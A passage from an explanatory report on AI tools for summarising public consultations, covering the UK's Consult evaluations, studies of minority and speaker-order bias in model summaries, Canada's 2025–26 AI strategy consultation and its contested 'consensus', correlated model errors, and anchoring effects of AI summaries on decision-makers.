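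The benefits comparison is also flawed because its two scores come from different phases. The 0.71 between reviewers comes from the first phase, and Consult's 0.82 comes from the second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. If that feedback made the themes clearer, it could have raised agreement between reviewers too.

A smaller test in the same evaluation suggests how much the score can depend on the phase. It used answers collected by a campaign website, including replies to a question about losing a disability benefit called PIP. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI considered the results encouraging overall, but the score nearly doubled between two phases of the same exercise, so it depends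 on more than the tool's accuracy.

The UK government also reported that in the water test Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison is uneven because Consult could match either of two groups, while each group could match only the other.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison if agreement means choosing exactly the same themes. Out of 100 answers, the two groups agreed on 55 and differed on 45, and Consult matched neither group on 17. If all 17 were among the 55, Consult matched both groups on 38 answers and one group on 45, so its average agreement with a single group was (38 + 38 + 45) / 2 = 60.5%. If none of the 17 were among the 55, Consult matched both groups on 55 answers and one group on 28, for an average of 69%. Its real lead over the human figure of 55% was therefore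 between about 6 and 14 percentage points, rather than 28. The F1 scores, which compare one pair at a time, also put Consult modestly ahead.

A tool that is accurate on average may still be less accurate for some respondents. In the benefits test, Consult scored almost the same on answers from people who reported a disability or health condition (0.819) as on answers from those who did not (0.815). The Department for Transport also found no systematic difference between demographic groups. However, it cites a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues in which models' errors in sorting interviews varied with the interviewee's characteristics, though not in a consistent direction.

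### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

According to the UK government, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Water Commission in about two hours for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results. The government says the tool helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. This doesn't show that Consult's output changed the decision.

Staff cannot have checked every answer in 22 hours. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per answer, they could have checked about 3,400, and many respondents answered several questions. The Independent Water Commission confirms that the evaluation used a sample.

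According to the commission's breakdown, 48,345 of the 50,114 responses (96%) came through four campaigns rather than as independent letters from the public. The largest campaign, run jointly by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, accounted for 28,458. Only 1,769 people and organisations responded through the commission's website, by email or by post.

Campaign responses are real responses, but they affect how percentages should be read. The commission merged answers from two campaign surveys into its main analysis where the questions matched, and noted where this had greatly increased the numbers. It treated the other 4,146 campaign responses separately because they did not follow its questionnaire. One group of 970 used a single template. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups.

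This division of labour is sensible, but it means Consult's scores only measure how well it sorted answers to set questions. They don't cover the long technical submissions, which probably contained much of the detailed argument.

When the UK government announced the Scottish results in May 2025, in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, it predicted that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every response. Progress has been slower than predicted. In September 2026 the Incubator for AI was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations, was not accepting new ones, and planned a wider release in 2027.

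### How a rare objection can disappear

Suppose 2,000 people respond to the speed-limit consultation, five warn that volunteer firefighters would take longer to reach their station, and the tool misses all five warnings. If those five people made no other point, their answers each score 0 instead of 1, and the average falls by 5/2,000, or 0.0025, from 0.76 to 0.7575, for example. If each also made a second point that the tool caught, their answers each score 0.67, and the average falls by only 0.0008.

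The margin of error on the Scottish score was about ±0.01, several times larger than either loss, so an evaluator looking at the average would have no reason to suspect that the firefighters were missing. The minister might well have wanted to hear about them, since one good objection in a consultation can matter more than a thousand repeated ones.

Scores for individual themes are more informative. Makinson and colleagues published the counts and corrections for one Scottish question with ten themes, which they labelled A to J. The precision and recall of five of them, calculated from those figures, are:

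| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers' count | In both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | 234 | 74% | 94% |
| B | 277 | 329 | 259 | 94% | 79% |
| F | 53 | 71 | 42 | 79% | 59% |
| H | 11 | 12 | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| J | 6 | 10 | 5 | 83% | 50% |

Consult missed half the mentions of J, the rarest theme, but found nearly all the mentions of H, the next rarest. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the misses, and the numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

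The two most common themes also changed places, with Consult ranking A first and the reviewers ranking B first. Makinson and colleagues consider such changes minor because no theme on this question moved more than one place. That is fair if officials read the whole table, but many summaries name only the most common view, and in those the swap changes the main finding.

Ranking tests can overlook rare views too. In the benefits evaluation, the Incubator for AI left out themes that applied to fewer than 5% of answers, because a few extra mentions can move a small theme several places in the ranking. This is a good statistical reason to exclude them, but as a result neither the average score nor the rankings would reveal the loss of a rare objection.

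A view can also be lost before the sorting starts, if nobody puts it on the list of themes. The Scottish reviewers could label an answer "Other" when it gave a reason that wasn't on the list. They used this label 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they were removing Consult's label "No Reason Given", so the tool had missed the person's reason entirely. The 793 figure overstates the problem, since reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or to record a negative tone. They later realised that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and were removed when it was shortened.

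The Department for Transport tested this stage separately. Without human help, its tool found about 75% of the themes that analysts had found in the same answers. In live consultations, where officials reviewed and corrected the tool's list, the original list contained 90% of the final themes. The tool also lists rare themes separately, which the department calls "golden insights".

Mistakes at this stage carry over to the next, because a tool cannot assign an answer to a theme that isn't on its list. The department cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which models worked from machine-made themes while people worked from their own. The best F1 score was 0.45.

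It is unknown whether people would make a better list. The department looked for studies comparing lists that separate human teams had built from the same responses, and found none. Its own guidance recommends building a list from 100 to 200 responses. A random sample of 200 from the 2,000 speed-limit responses would miss all five firefighter warnings about 59% of the time. Analysts might still notice one when sorting the remaining answers, but for large consultations they sometimes analyse only a sample. A tool that processes every response could at least find the warnings.

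### When the model writes the summary itself

An official without a tool like Consult can paste the responses into a chatbot and ask for a summary. This skips the list of themes, the labels and the counts, which leaves much less that anyone can check.

AI summaries did poorly in early tests. In a 2024 trial, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, had Meta's Llama 2 model summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry and gave its staff the same task. Assessors who did not know who or what had written each summary gave the staff's summaries 81% of the available marks and the model's 47%. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

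Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a much larger test called DeliberationBank. They asked 3,000 Americans for written opinions on ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugee policy, with 300 people per question. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

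The researchers also asked general-purpose models to rate the same summaries. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Only one person gave each rating, so human inconsistency probably explains some of the mismatch. Even so, a public body that asks one chatbot to write a summary and another to approve it is relying on a weak check.

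Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small model on the human ratings. It did better, with a correlation of about 0.48, and they used it to score summaries from 18 models. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked respondents whether they thought their views differed from those of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the other respondents. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers had converted the ratings from a five-point scale, on which 0.08 equals roughly 0.6 of a point and 0.02 equals less than 0.2.

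People can be wrong about whether their view is unusual, so the researchers also used software to pick out opinions that differed in meaning from the rest. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower, or 0.3 of a point. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by about 0.001. The two methods mostly identified different people. For example, one person made the unusual argument that tariffs restart conversations about race but did not feel in the minority. Another felt in the minority only because they were unsure about tariffs.

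These gaps are consistent but small, and hard to interpret. A faithful summary should give less space to a view that fewer people hold, so some gap is appropriate. The scores also come from a trained model whose scores agree moderately with people's, and which may be worse at detecting unusual opinions in a summary. The evidence supports the concern that models underrepresent minority views, but does not show that they routinely leave them out entirely.

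In their detailed test of order bias, Zhu and colleagues had two models summarise 500 and then 1,000 comments. They found no consistent advantage for comments near the beginning or end, although their introduction lists order bias among the findings.

Order did matter in parliamentary debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. A separate model then reconstructed what each speaker had said from each summary, which was impossible if the summary left the speaker out. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

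A new measure scores summaries speaker by speaker because ordinary tests barely penalise a summary that credits people with each other's opinions. In one example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. Swapping John's and Paul's positions lowered the ordinary score only from 0.79 to 0.72, but lowered the speaker-by-speaker score from 0.77 to 0.50. A weakness of the new measure is that it gave an accurate paraphrase only 0.56.

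The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate less well than those at the start, and two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many middle speakers entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix this.

The researchers then split the job into stages. The model first wrote a structured note on each speech, recording its issue, position, arguments and proposals. It next summarised all the issues together, all the positions together, and so on, and finally combined these into one text. The researchers' statistical model implies the following average scores for speakers at different points in a debate:

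| Model and method | First speaker | Middle | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3, one step | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3, in stages | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Working in stages made the treatment of speakers more equal, partly because the two stronger models gave less weight to the first speaker. Gemma 3, a very small model, still represented everybody badly. GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order even without the stages. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the sizes of the gaps may be out of date. The method is still useful because it produces notes that staff can check against the speeches. Consult's labels allow similar checks.

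The Claude models still represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully, even when working from the official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that those translations may already have lost some of the meaning, often because translators had worked through a third language. The Claude models also included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, mainly omitting other parties' points rather than misreporting them. Phi-4 similarly favoured left-of-centre speakers, but the researchers could measure this only after the staged method had stopped the model from leaving out so many speakers.

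## Agreement and the appearance of agreement

Officials can correctly sort every consultation response by subject and still overstate how far people agree. To report agreement, they also have to decide what it means, and the usual word for it, "consensus", has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of "consensus"

Suppose 100 people answer a consultation on a lower speed limit in towns.

| Meaning | What must be true | How officials could find out |
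|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 100 hold the view | Ask each person |
| Majority | At least 51 hold the view | Ask each person |
| Acceptance | All 100 can live with the proposal, even if it is nobody's first choice | Show each person the proposal and ask |
| No recorded objection | Nobody's objection is on file | Read the file |

The last of these is the weakest, but it has a legitimate use. Under the 1994 agreement that set up the World Trade Organization, members have reached consensus if none of those present formally objects. This works because the members have the proposal in front of them and know that their silence will count as consent. People who answer a consultation have neither advantage, because officials don't write the sentence respondents supposedly agree with until the replies are in.

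Participants rate the Habermas Machine's finished statement, and their ratings measure something close to acceptance. Participants usually don't rate a theme summary before it goes to its readers.

Apparent consensus is agreement that a text conveys but its sources do not contain. Even a true sentence can create it. Suppose 40 of the 100 people write that buses must keep to their timetables, five write that safety matters more than timetables, and 55 don't mention buses. "Respondents stressed the need to protect bus timetables" is true of the 40, but a reader could easily take it to mean most of the 100. An official who wants a figure might write that 89% of those who raised the issue agreed, because 40 of the 45 people who mentioned timetables wanted to protect them. If a later draft drops "of those who raised the issue", readers will think 89% of all respondents wanted to protect timetables,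 when only 40% said so.

If the software also missed the five dissenters, no objection is on record, and "general consensus" looks like a safe phrase. A minister can then announce that the public will accept the lower limit as long as the buses run on time, although nobody asked the public whether it would.

### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

In October 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. That averages fewer than six answers per participant and about 2,500 per question, so the "respondents" to an average question were roughly a fifth of the participants. A task force of 28 experts also submitted 32 reports.

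In December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that an in-house AI platform was translating and summarising the comments in line with the government's rules, Global News reported. The department used a commercial survey tool and a system built on four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The system sorted responses into themes and subthemes and labelled them by question, subject and sentiment. The department processed the expert reports the same way.

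Staff checked the work at several stages and wanted the system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. If it only just met that target, about 6,500 responses were miscategorized. Errors on that scale matter far more if they fall mostly on one point of view than if they are scattered at random. The department also consulted outside researchers, who suggested how to use the expert reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions".

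The summary report came out in February 2026. ISED disclosed that some of the report's text was "paraphrased or taken directly" from the system's output, but did not mark which parts.

Some critics had refused to take part. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for a longer deadline, a fairer task force and a rewritten survey. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the group behind the letter announced a boycott and set up a rival "People's Consultation on AI", and that the official summary doesn't mention the controversy. Even a perfectly accurate analysis of the 64,600 responses would have left out the boycotters' views.

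### How "divided" became "balanced"

The report's first finding from the public is that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to "attract, retain and develop top AI talent". *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, pointed out that the report gives no number to support this. The finding also nearly repeats one of the department's questions, which asked what efforts were needed to "attract, develop and retain top AI talent". Anyone who answered with a suggestion could appear to support the goal. A person who thought Canada had more urgent things to do would have had to reject the question.

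Other disagreements become less visible over the course of the report. In the section on helping Canadian AI companies to grow, ISED wrote that "skepticism runs deep" and that many respondents put education and social safety nets ahead of global dominance. In the conclusion, it wrote that "opinion was clear" that these companies need growth support, mentorship and government contracts. The sceptics' views are reflected there only in a phrase about preferring sustainable growth to hype.

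The same thing happened to the public's overall view of AI. Halfway through the report, stakeholders were "divided" between optimism and scepticism. By the conclusion, respondents and stakeholders "emphasized the need for a balanced approach". Optimists and sceptics might both favour balance but would probably disagree about where it lies. The department's shorter web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, leaves out the division and lists the themes as instructions, such as "Build sovereign compute and data infrastructure". It also gives the technology sector's share of participants as 35%, but omits that this is a share of only the 1,860 people who named a sector. The 645 technology workers were less than 6% of all participants.

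The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) then reported the agreement to its clients, listing as a key takeaway that commentators across industry, academia and government had emphasised a "balanced approach".

The report explicitly claims "general consensus among participants" only once, about public trust in AI. According to the report, participants agreed that trust requires openness, accountability and firm governance, supported by certification, outside audits and AI education. Scassa finds this "rather convenient", because these tools amount to self-regulation unless backed by law, and the government was probably already heading in that direction. Elsewhere in the report, respondents wanted strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for breaking the rules. Scassa is right that the conclusion softens these demands, though it still mentions strict liability laws.

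The report can reasonably be defended as a summary of the discussion. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who works on AI risk, told BetaKit that such documents are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was". ISED made a similar point in its conclusion, warning that its statements were summaries and did not give "a granular view". That may be enough for a reader looking for policy ideas, but it can't support phrases such as "general consensus" and "opinion was clear", which are claims about how many people agreed.

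### The experts' "illusion of consensus"

The strongest criticism concerned the expert reports. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist argued that the department had turned blunt and conflicting advice into "government-speak". He wrote that the experts saw Canada's problem as a failure to build on its research, while the government's summary presented every goal as equally important. Some experts thought grants shielded companies from the market and government contracts would help more. Above all, the experts disagreed about how far to regulate AI, but the summary made trust look like a settled objective.

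To reach these conclusions, Geist uploaded all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. The department said it had used its models to "identify common themes". A model told to look for disagreement will tend to find more of it than one told to look for common ground, so the different instructions may explain part of the contrast.

Two people who read the reports without relying on AI summaries offer a better test. For BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, a reporter read all 348 pages. The experts largely agreed that Canada is strong in AI research but weak at turning it into business, and that it lacks computing capacity and capital. Their remedies varied widely and sometimes conflicted. Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser at the department, also read all the reports and concluded in BetaKit's *An insider’s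 take on Canada’s AI task force report* that "the diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not".

The clearest conflict is over regulation. Daniel Debow of Build Canada wanted rules to stay "clear and lightweight" and opposed reviving the government's failed AI bill. Mary Wells of the University of Waterloo wanted "red lines" that AI may not cross and an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI. The department's summary describes "widespread support" for "streamlined regulatory frameworks that include tiered risk assessments". This wording obscures the disagreement, because Debow could read "streamlined" as a promise of fewer rules and Wells could read "tiered" as a promise of strict rules for dangerous uses.

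Geist is also right about grants. Sonia Sennik of Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme, asked for "procurement over grants", and James Neufeld of the company Samdesk complained that grants tie up talent in "zombie" companies. The department reported the calls for better procurement, but listed grants among the experts' proposals without mentioning that some experts considered grants part of the problem.

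The charge is weaker on government delay. Geist is right that the summary doesn't acknowledge that delay might already be harming Canada, but it does list outdated IT systems and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" as barriers.

The human readings therefore support Geist's main point, that the summary hid real disagreement among the experts. They don't show whether that disagreement was lost in the models' output or in the officials' editing. Officials wrote bland summaries long before they had language models, and Scassa observes that people spin results all the time, but she thinks describing a technical method can make the result seem objective. Comparing the models' raw output with the published text would show where the disagreement was lost, but critics haven't had access even to the prompts.

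They did have the expert reports and the public's responses, which the department published straight away. Scassa credits this openness with making Geist's criticism possible, and wants it to become standard practice.

### Counting words in the public's responses

In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, political scientist Blair Attard-Frost accused the department of flattening the public's views and the experts' advice into a "false consensus". Attard-Frost objected that the summary recommends both robust and streamlined regulation without indicating how many people wanted each.

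For *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, BetaKit staff drew up lists of keywords and used a short program to search the responses for them. Words about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of responses and words about its harms in 34.6%. By narrower theme, economic growth came up in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided.

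The count shows that people raised harms about as often as benefits, which the department's summary does not show. It is much weaker evidence of what people thought, because it relied on keywords. "Ethical" was a keyword for harm, so praise for Canada's record on ethical AI would have counted as worry, and a complaint that AI was a waste of investment could have counted as a benefit.

The department's questions also supplied some of the words people used in their answers. BetaKit's ten most common word families were ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment, talent, funding, training and education. The first seven appear in the questions. "Environment" appears there in the phrase "business enabling environment", so some of the people who used the word may not have meant the natural environment.

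A summary can create apparent disagreement as well as apparent consensus. Two similar percentages do not prove that there are two camps, because one entry can mention both benefits and harms. If no entry mentioned both, about 70% of entries mentioned one or the other. If the overlap was as large as possible, the same third of entries accounts for nearly all of both figures, and many of the people who wrote them may have been weighing the pros and cons.

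BetaKit asked the minister's office about its findings and how the department had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data and said the government was working to hear more from underrepresented groups and regions, but did not comment on the weighting.

### How the strategy used the consultation

The government released the strategy on 4 June 2026. *AI for All* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Torys, describes it as "synthesizing over 11,000 submissions". But ISED's 50-page *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) mentions the consultation only in the minister's opening message. In it, Solomon promises to be open to AI's opportunities and candid about the concerns, and calls this "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". The message gives the number of submissions but no figures on their content.

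By this point the account of the consultation no longer mentioned that the public was divided. In the strategy's section on the state of AI in Canada, however, ISED reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that Canadians as a whole told their government what they wanted.

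Several of the strategy's measures match themes in the February report, including a certification scheme for trustworthy AI, free AI training and more computing capacity under Canadian control, but this doesn't show that the consultation produced them. BetaKit noted in February that many of the report's takeaways echoed what Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, had been advocating before the consultation.

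The strategy omits one prominent request. The February report recorded calls for stronger intellectual property laws, and for creators to give consent and receive fair pay when AI companies use their work. The word "copyright" does not appear in the strategy, according to Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026). The strategy does offer a $50 million programme to help creators use AI "on their own terms", but that is different from paying them when AI companies use their work. The government may still act on copyright, so the omission is weak evidence that it ignored what it heard. It does show that a view can appear in the summary and still be left out of the strategy.

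### When several models give the same answer

Attard-Frost also wondered why the department needed four models instead of one or two. A public body might hope that using several models will offset the errors of each, or that a conclusion is more likely to be true if it appears in all their outputs. How well this works depends on whether the models make different errors.

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. The table shows what their agreement is worth.

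| How the advisers' errors are related | All three right | All three wrong | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Identical on half the questions | 65.6% | 10.4% | 86.3% |
| Identical on every question | 80% | 20% | 80% |

If the errors are independent, all three advisers are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of questions, so their agreement is strong evidence. If they always give identical answers, the second and third advisers add nothing. In the middle row, they act as one adviser on half the questions and independently on the other half. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisers, though it may look reassuring because it happens more often (76% of the time compared with 52%).

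Language models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. Choosing the best model from each of four companies therefore doesn't guarantee four independent opinions.

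The most likely reason is that the companies train their models on much the same text, so a mistake that is common on the web can end up in all the models. Part of the overlap may be less worrying, because some questions have one tempting wrong answer that people would also choose.

Human experts also read the same textbooks and one another's papers, and if they are all repeating one famous study, their agreement is worth less than the top row suggests. But experts can have separate evidence. If three traffic engineers have each measured the effect of a lower speed limit in a different town, their agreement rests on three sets of measurements, rather than the single set behind three models that learned from the same report on one town. A reader can ask the engineers what their conclusions are based on and check. A model can also give sources, but these may not be what produced its answer.

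Correlated errors also matter when one model checks another's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models grew more capable.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and neither study measured how often models misread consultation responses in the same way. Such shared errors would matter if an office, to save time, had three models label every response and asked staff to check only those on which the models disagreed. With errors like those in the middle row, staff would never see the 10.4% of responses that all three models got wrong. A sarcastic reply that all three took for support would count as support in the summary. To find such cases, the office would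 also have to check a random sample of the responses on which the models agreed.

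## Anchoring on the first text read

Even a faithful summary can anchor a decision just because people read it first. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes anchoring as starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration of anchoring, people watched the spin of a wheel numbered from 0 to 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

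The order in which people see the same information can change their judgment. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, and their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

### The anchoring index

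The anchoring index measures how far the anchor moves people's answers:

index = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. The index for the wheel is 20/55, or about 0.36. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, credits the measure to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) and puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6.

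Suppose a committee has to set a budget for the new speed limit. Half the members read a draft proposing £10m and the other half read one proposing £50m. The two groups' median answers are £18m and £34m, so the anchoring index is (34 − 18) / (50 − 10) = 0.4, which is typical.

These are the answers the committee would give if every member started with about £23.3m in mind and gave the draft's figure 40% of the weight. A real committee usually receives only one draft. If that draft proposes £50m, the members settle on about £34m and don't learn that another draft would have led them to £18m.

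### When following the first text is reasonable

A number from a spun wheel has no bearing on the United Nations, but a draft budget may contain real information. The index is 0.4 whether members are learning from a £50m figure that engineers costed or mistakenly moving towards one that the model carried over from an unrelated scheme.

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) objects to applying that term to everyone who follows an AI's advice. In one experiment Collins discusses, researchers told people that an AI was 85% accurate, but it was only about 60% accurate in one of the main tasks. People with the AI's help did better than unaided people when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Collins argues that trusting the AI was reasonable given what people had been told, and that in most such experiments people depart too far from good advice.

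A member who defers accepts the £50m because they trust whoever produced it, and would do so even if they read the draft last. Framing depends on the draft's wording and can also influence a member at any point in the reading.

Changing the reading order helps distinguish anchoring from other explanations. People who simply learn from a summary and a set of submissions should reach the same conclusion whichever they read first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a test in which participants who saw an anchor before background information stayed closer to the anchor than those who saw it afterwards, by about half a standard deviation. If participants had favoured the most recent information, the result would have been the reverse.

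### How a summary anchors without numbers

Many consensus outputs contain no figure for a committee to adopt, but they can still give it a starting position. If the speed-limit summary lists a lower limit everywhere, a lower limit near schools, and no change, those become the committee's options. A member who prefers a lower limit only at night has to persuade the others to add a fourth option.

The order of issues matters too. A committee that reads about bus timetables first may spend most of its meeting on them and judge the other issues by how they would affect the buses.

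Default wording may be the strongest of these anchors. If the draft recommends "a lower limit with exemptions for through roads", most amendments will widen or narrow the exemptions. A member who wants no exemptions needs a majority to delete words that nobody on the committee chose. Participants in the Habermas Machine study were in a similar position because they criticised the draft that had won the first round.

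There is less evidence for anchoring on text than for anchoring on numbers. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) considers votes in which people may approve as many options as they like. It proves that if early options serve as a reference point for later ones, changing the order can change the winner even though nobody's underlying preferences have changed. The proof does not show how common this is in committees.

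### Reading the AI summary before or after the originals

The most direct evidence on where to place an AI summary comes from a shopping experiment. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports a preregistered study of 278 US adults who imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read the Amazon description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and finally the other. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

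The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the summary first or the reviews first for every product. They took Amazon's real summaries and made positive and negative versions by reversing the judgments, for example changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use". Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews across the four products.

Summaries moved people's attitudes towards the product by 0.64 of a point on average. Their influence depended heavily on the order, and the regression results imply these average shifts in the summary's direction:

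| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Averaged over both sources, the order effect was 0.25 points for attitudes and 0.22 points for buying.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors people's judgment and that only the reviews can displace an existing anchor. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. They measured how far people's ratings moved immediately after each text, and any text is likely to move people more when they have little else to go on. They did not compare final ratings between the two reading orders. Reviews that contradicted an earlier summary moved people further than reviews that agreed with it, so the summary may have lost much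 of its early advantage by the end. This is reassuring for readers who go on to the originals, but a minister who reads only the summary would miss any such correction.

Participants also underestimated the summaries. When they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, they put the summary above the reviews only 15.6% of the time. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had moved them more, and in about 5% they made the opposite mistake. Since some participants were influenced more by a text they considered less helpful, asking officials whether a summary swayed them is a poor way to find out. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a ranking can't show whether anyone thought the summary was useless.

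Officials have more at stake than shoppers, often know the subject and may have to defend their decision in public. The altered summaries were also more one-sided than Amazon's usually are, which probably increased their influence.

An experiment closer to policy found a weaker effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health issues. An AI summary at the top of the page moved attitudes to the issue more than the same summary in the middle, but placement accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation and had no detectable effect on support for related policies. People could see the whole page at once, so this was a milder test than making them read one text before the other.

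### Evidence from judges, doctors and elected members

No published experiment appears to have tested how legislators respond to a consensus output shown before or after they form a view. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other professionals and other kinds of advice.

Judges are susceptible to anchors that come from people. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews several experiments on this, including one by Englich and colleagues (2006) on how irrelevant anchors influence experts' sentencing decisions. It also cites Bushway and colleagues (2012), who used errors in sentencing guideline calculations to study court records and found signs of anchoring in real cases.

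Machine advice seems to have had less effect in court. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, some judges saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. They followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects. These findings suggest that officials can resist a machine's first answer. But a judge can check a narrow prediction like a risk score against the case file, whereas officials may read a consensus summary instead of the source material.

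Other professionals give a machine's figure considerable weight even after making their own estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged cases alone, then revised their estimates with an AI's advice, moving 51% of the way towards it on average. A committee member who wrote down £20m, then read £40m in a draft and moved by the same proportion, would end up at about £30m. If the AI was usually right, some of that movement improved the experts' estimates.

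Researchers could run such tests on politicians. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes an online experiment on evidence and opinion with 232 elected local policymakers in the US, including mayors and school board officials. PoliSciData's *Politicians Not Immune* summarises experiments in which serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as citizens to several common errors in making choices. It would be unwise to assume that elected members resist anchors better than the public does.

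### Recording a view first

One remedy is to have members write down their own view before they open the summary. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this. They were modelled on public-sector systems, in which officials usually see the machine's assessment first and then confirm or modify it.

In the first experiment, 150 members of the Spanish public read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Some gave their own judgment before seeing what they believed was an AI's assessment, and others gave theirs afterwards. In the last case, the assessment contradicted the testimony. Of those who judged first, 66.2% got that case right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

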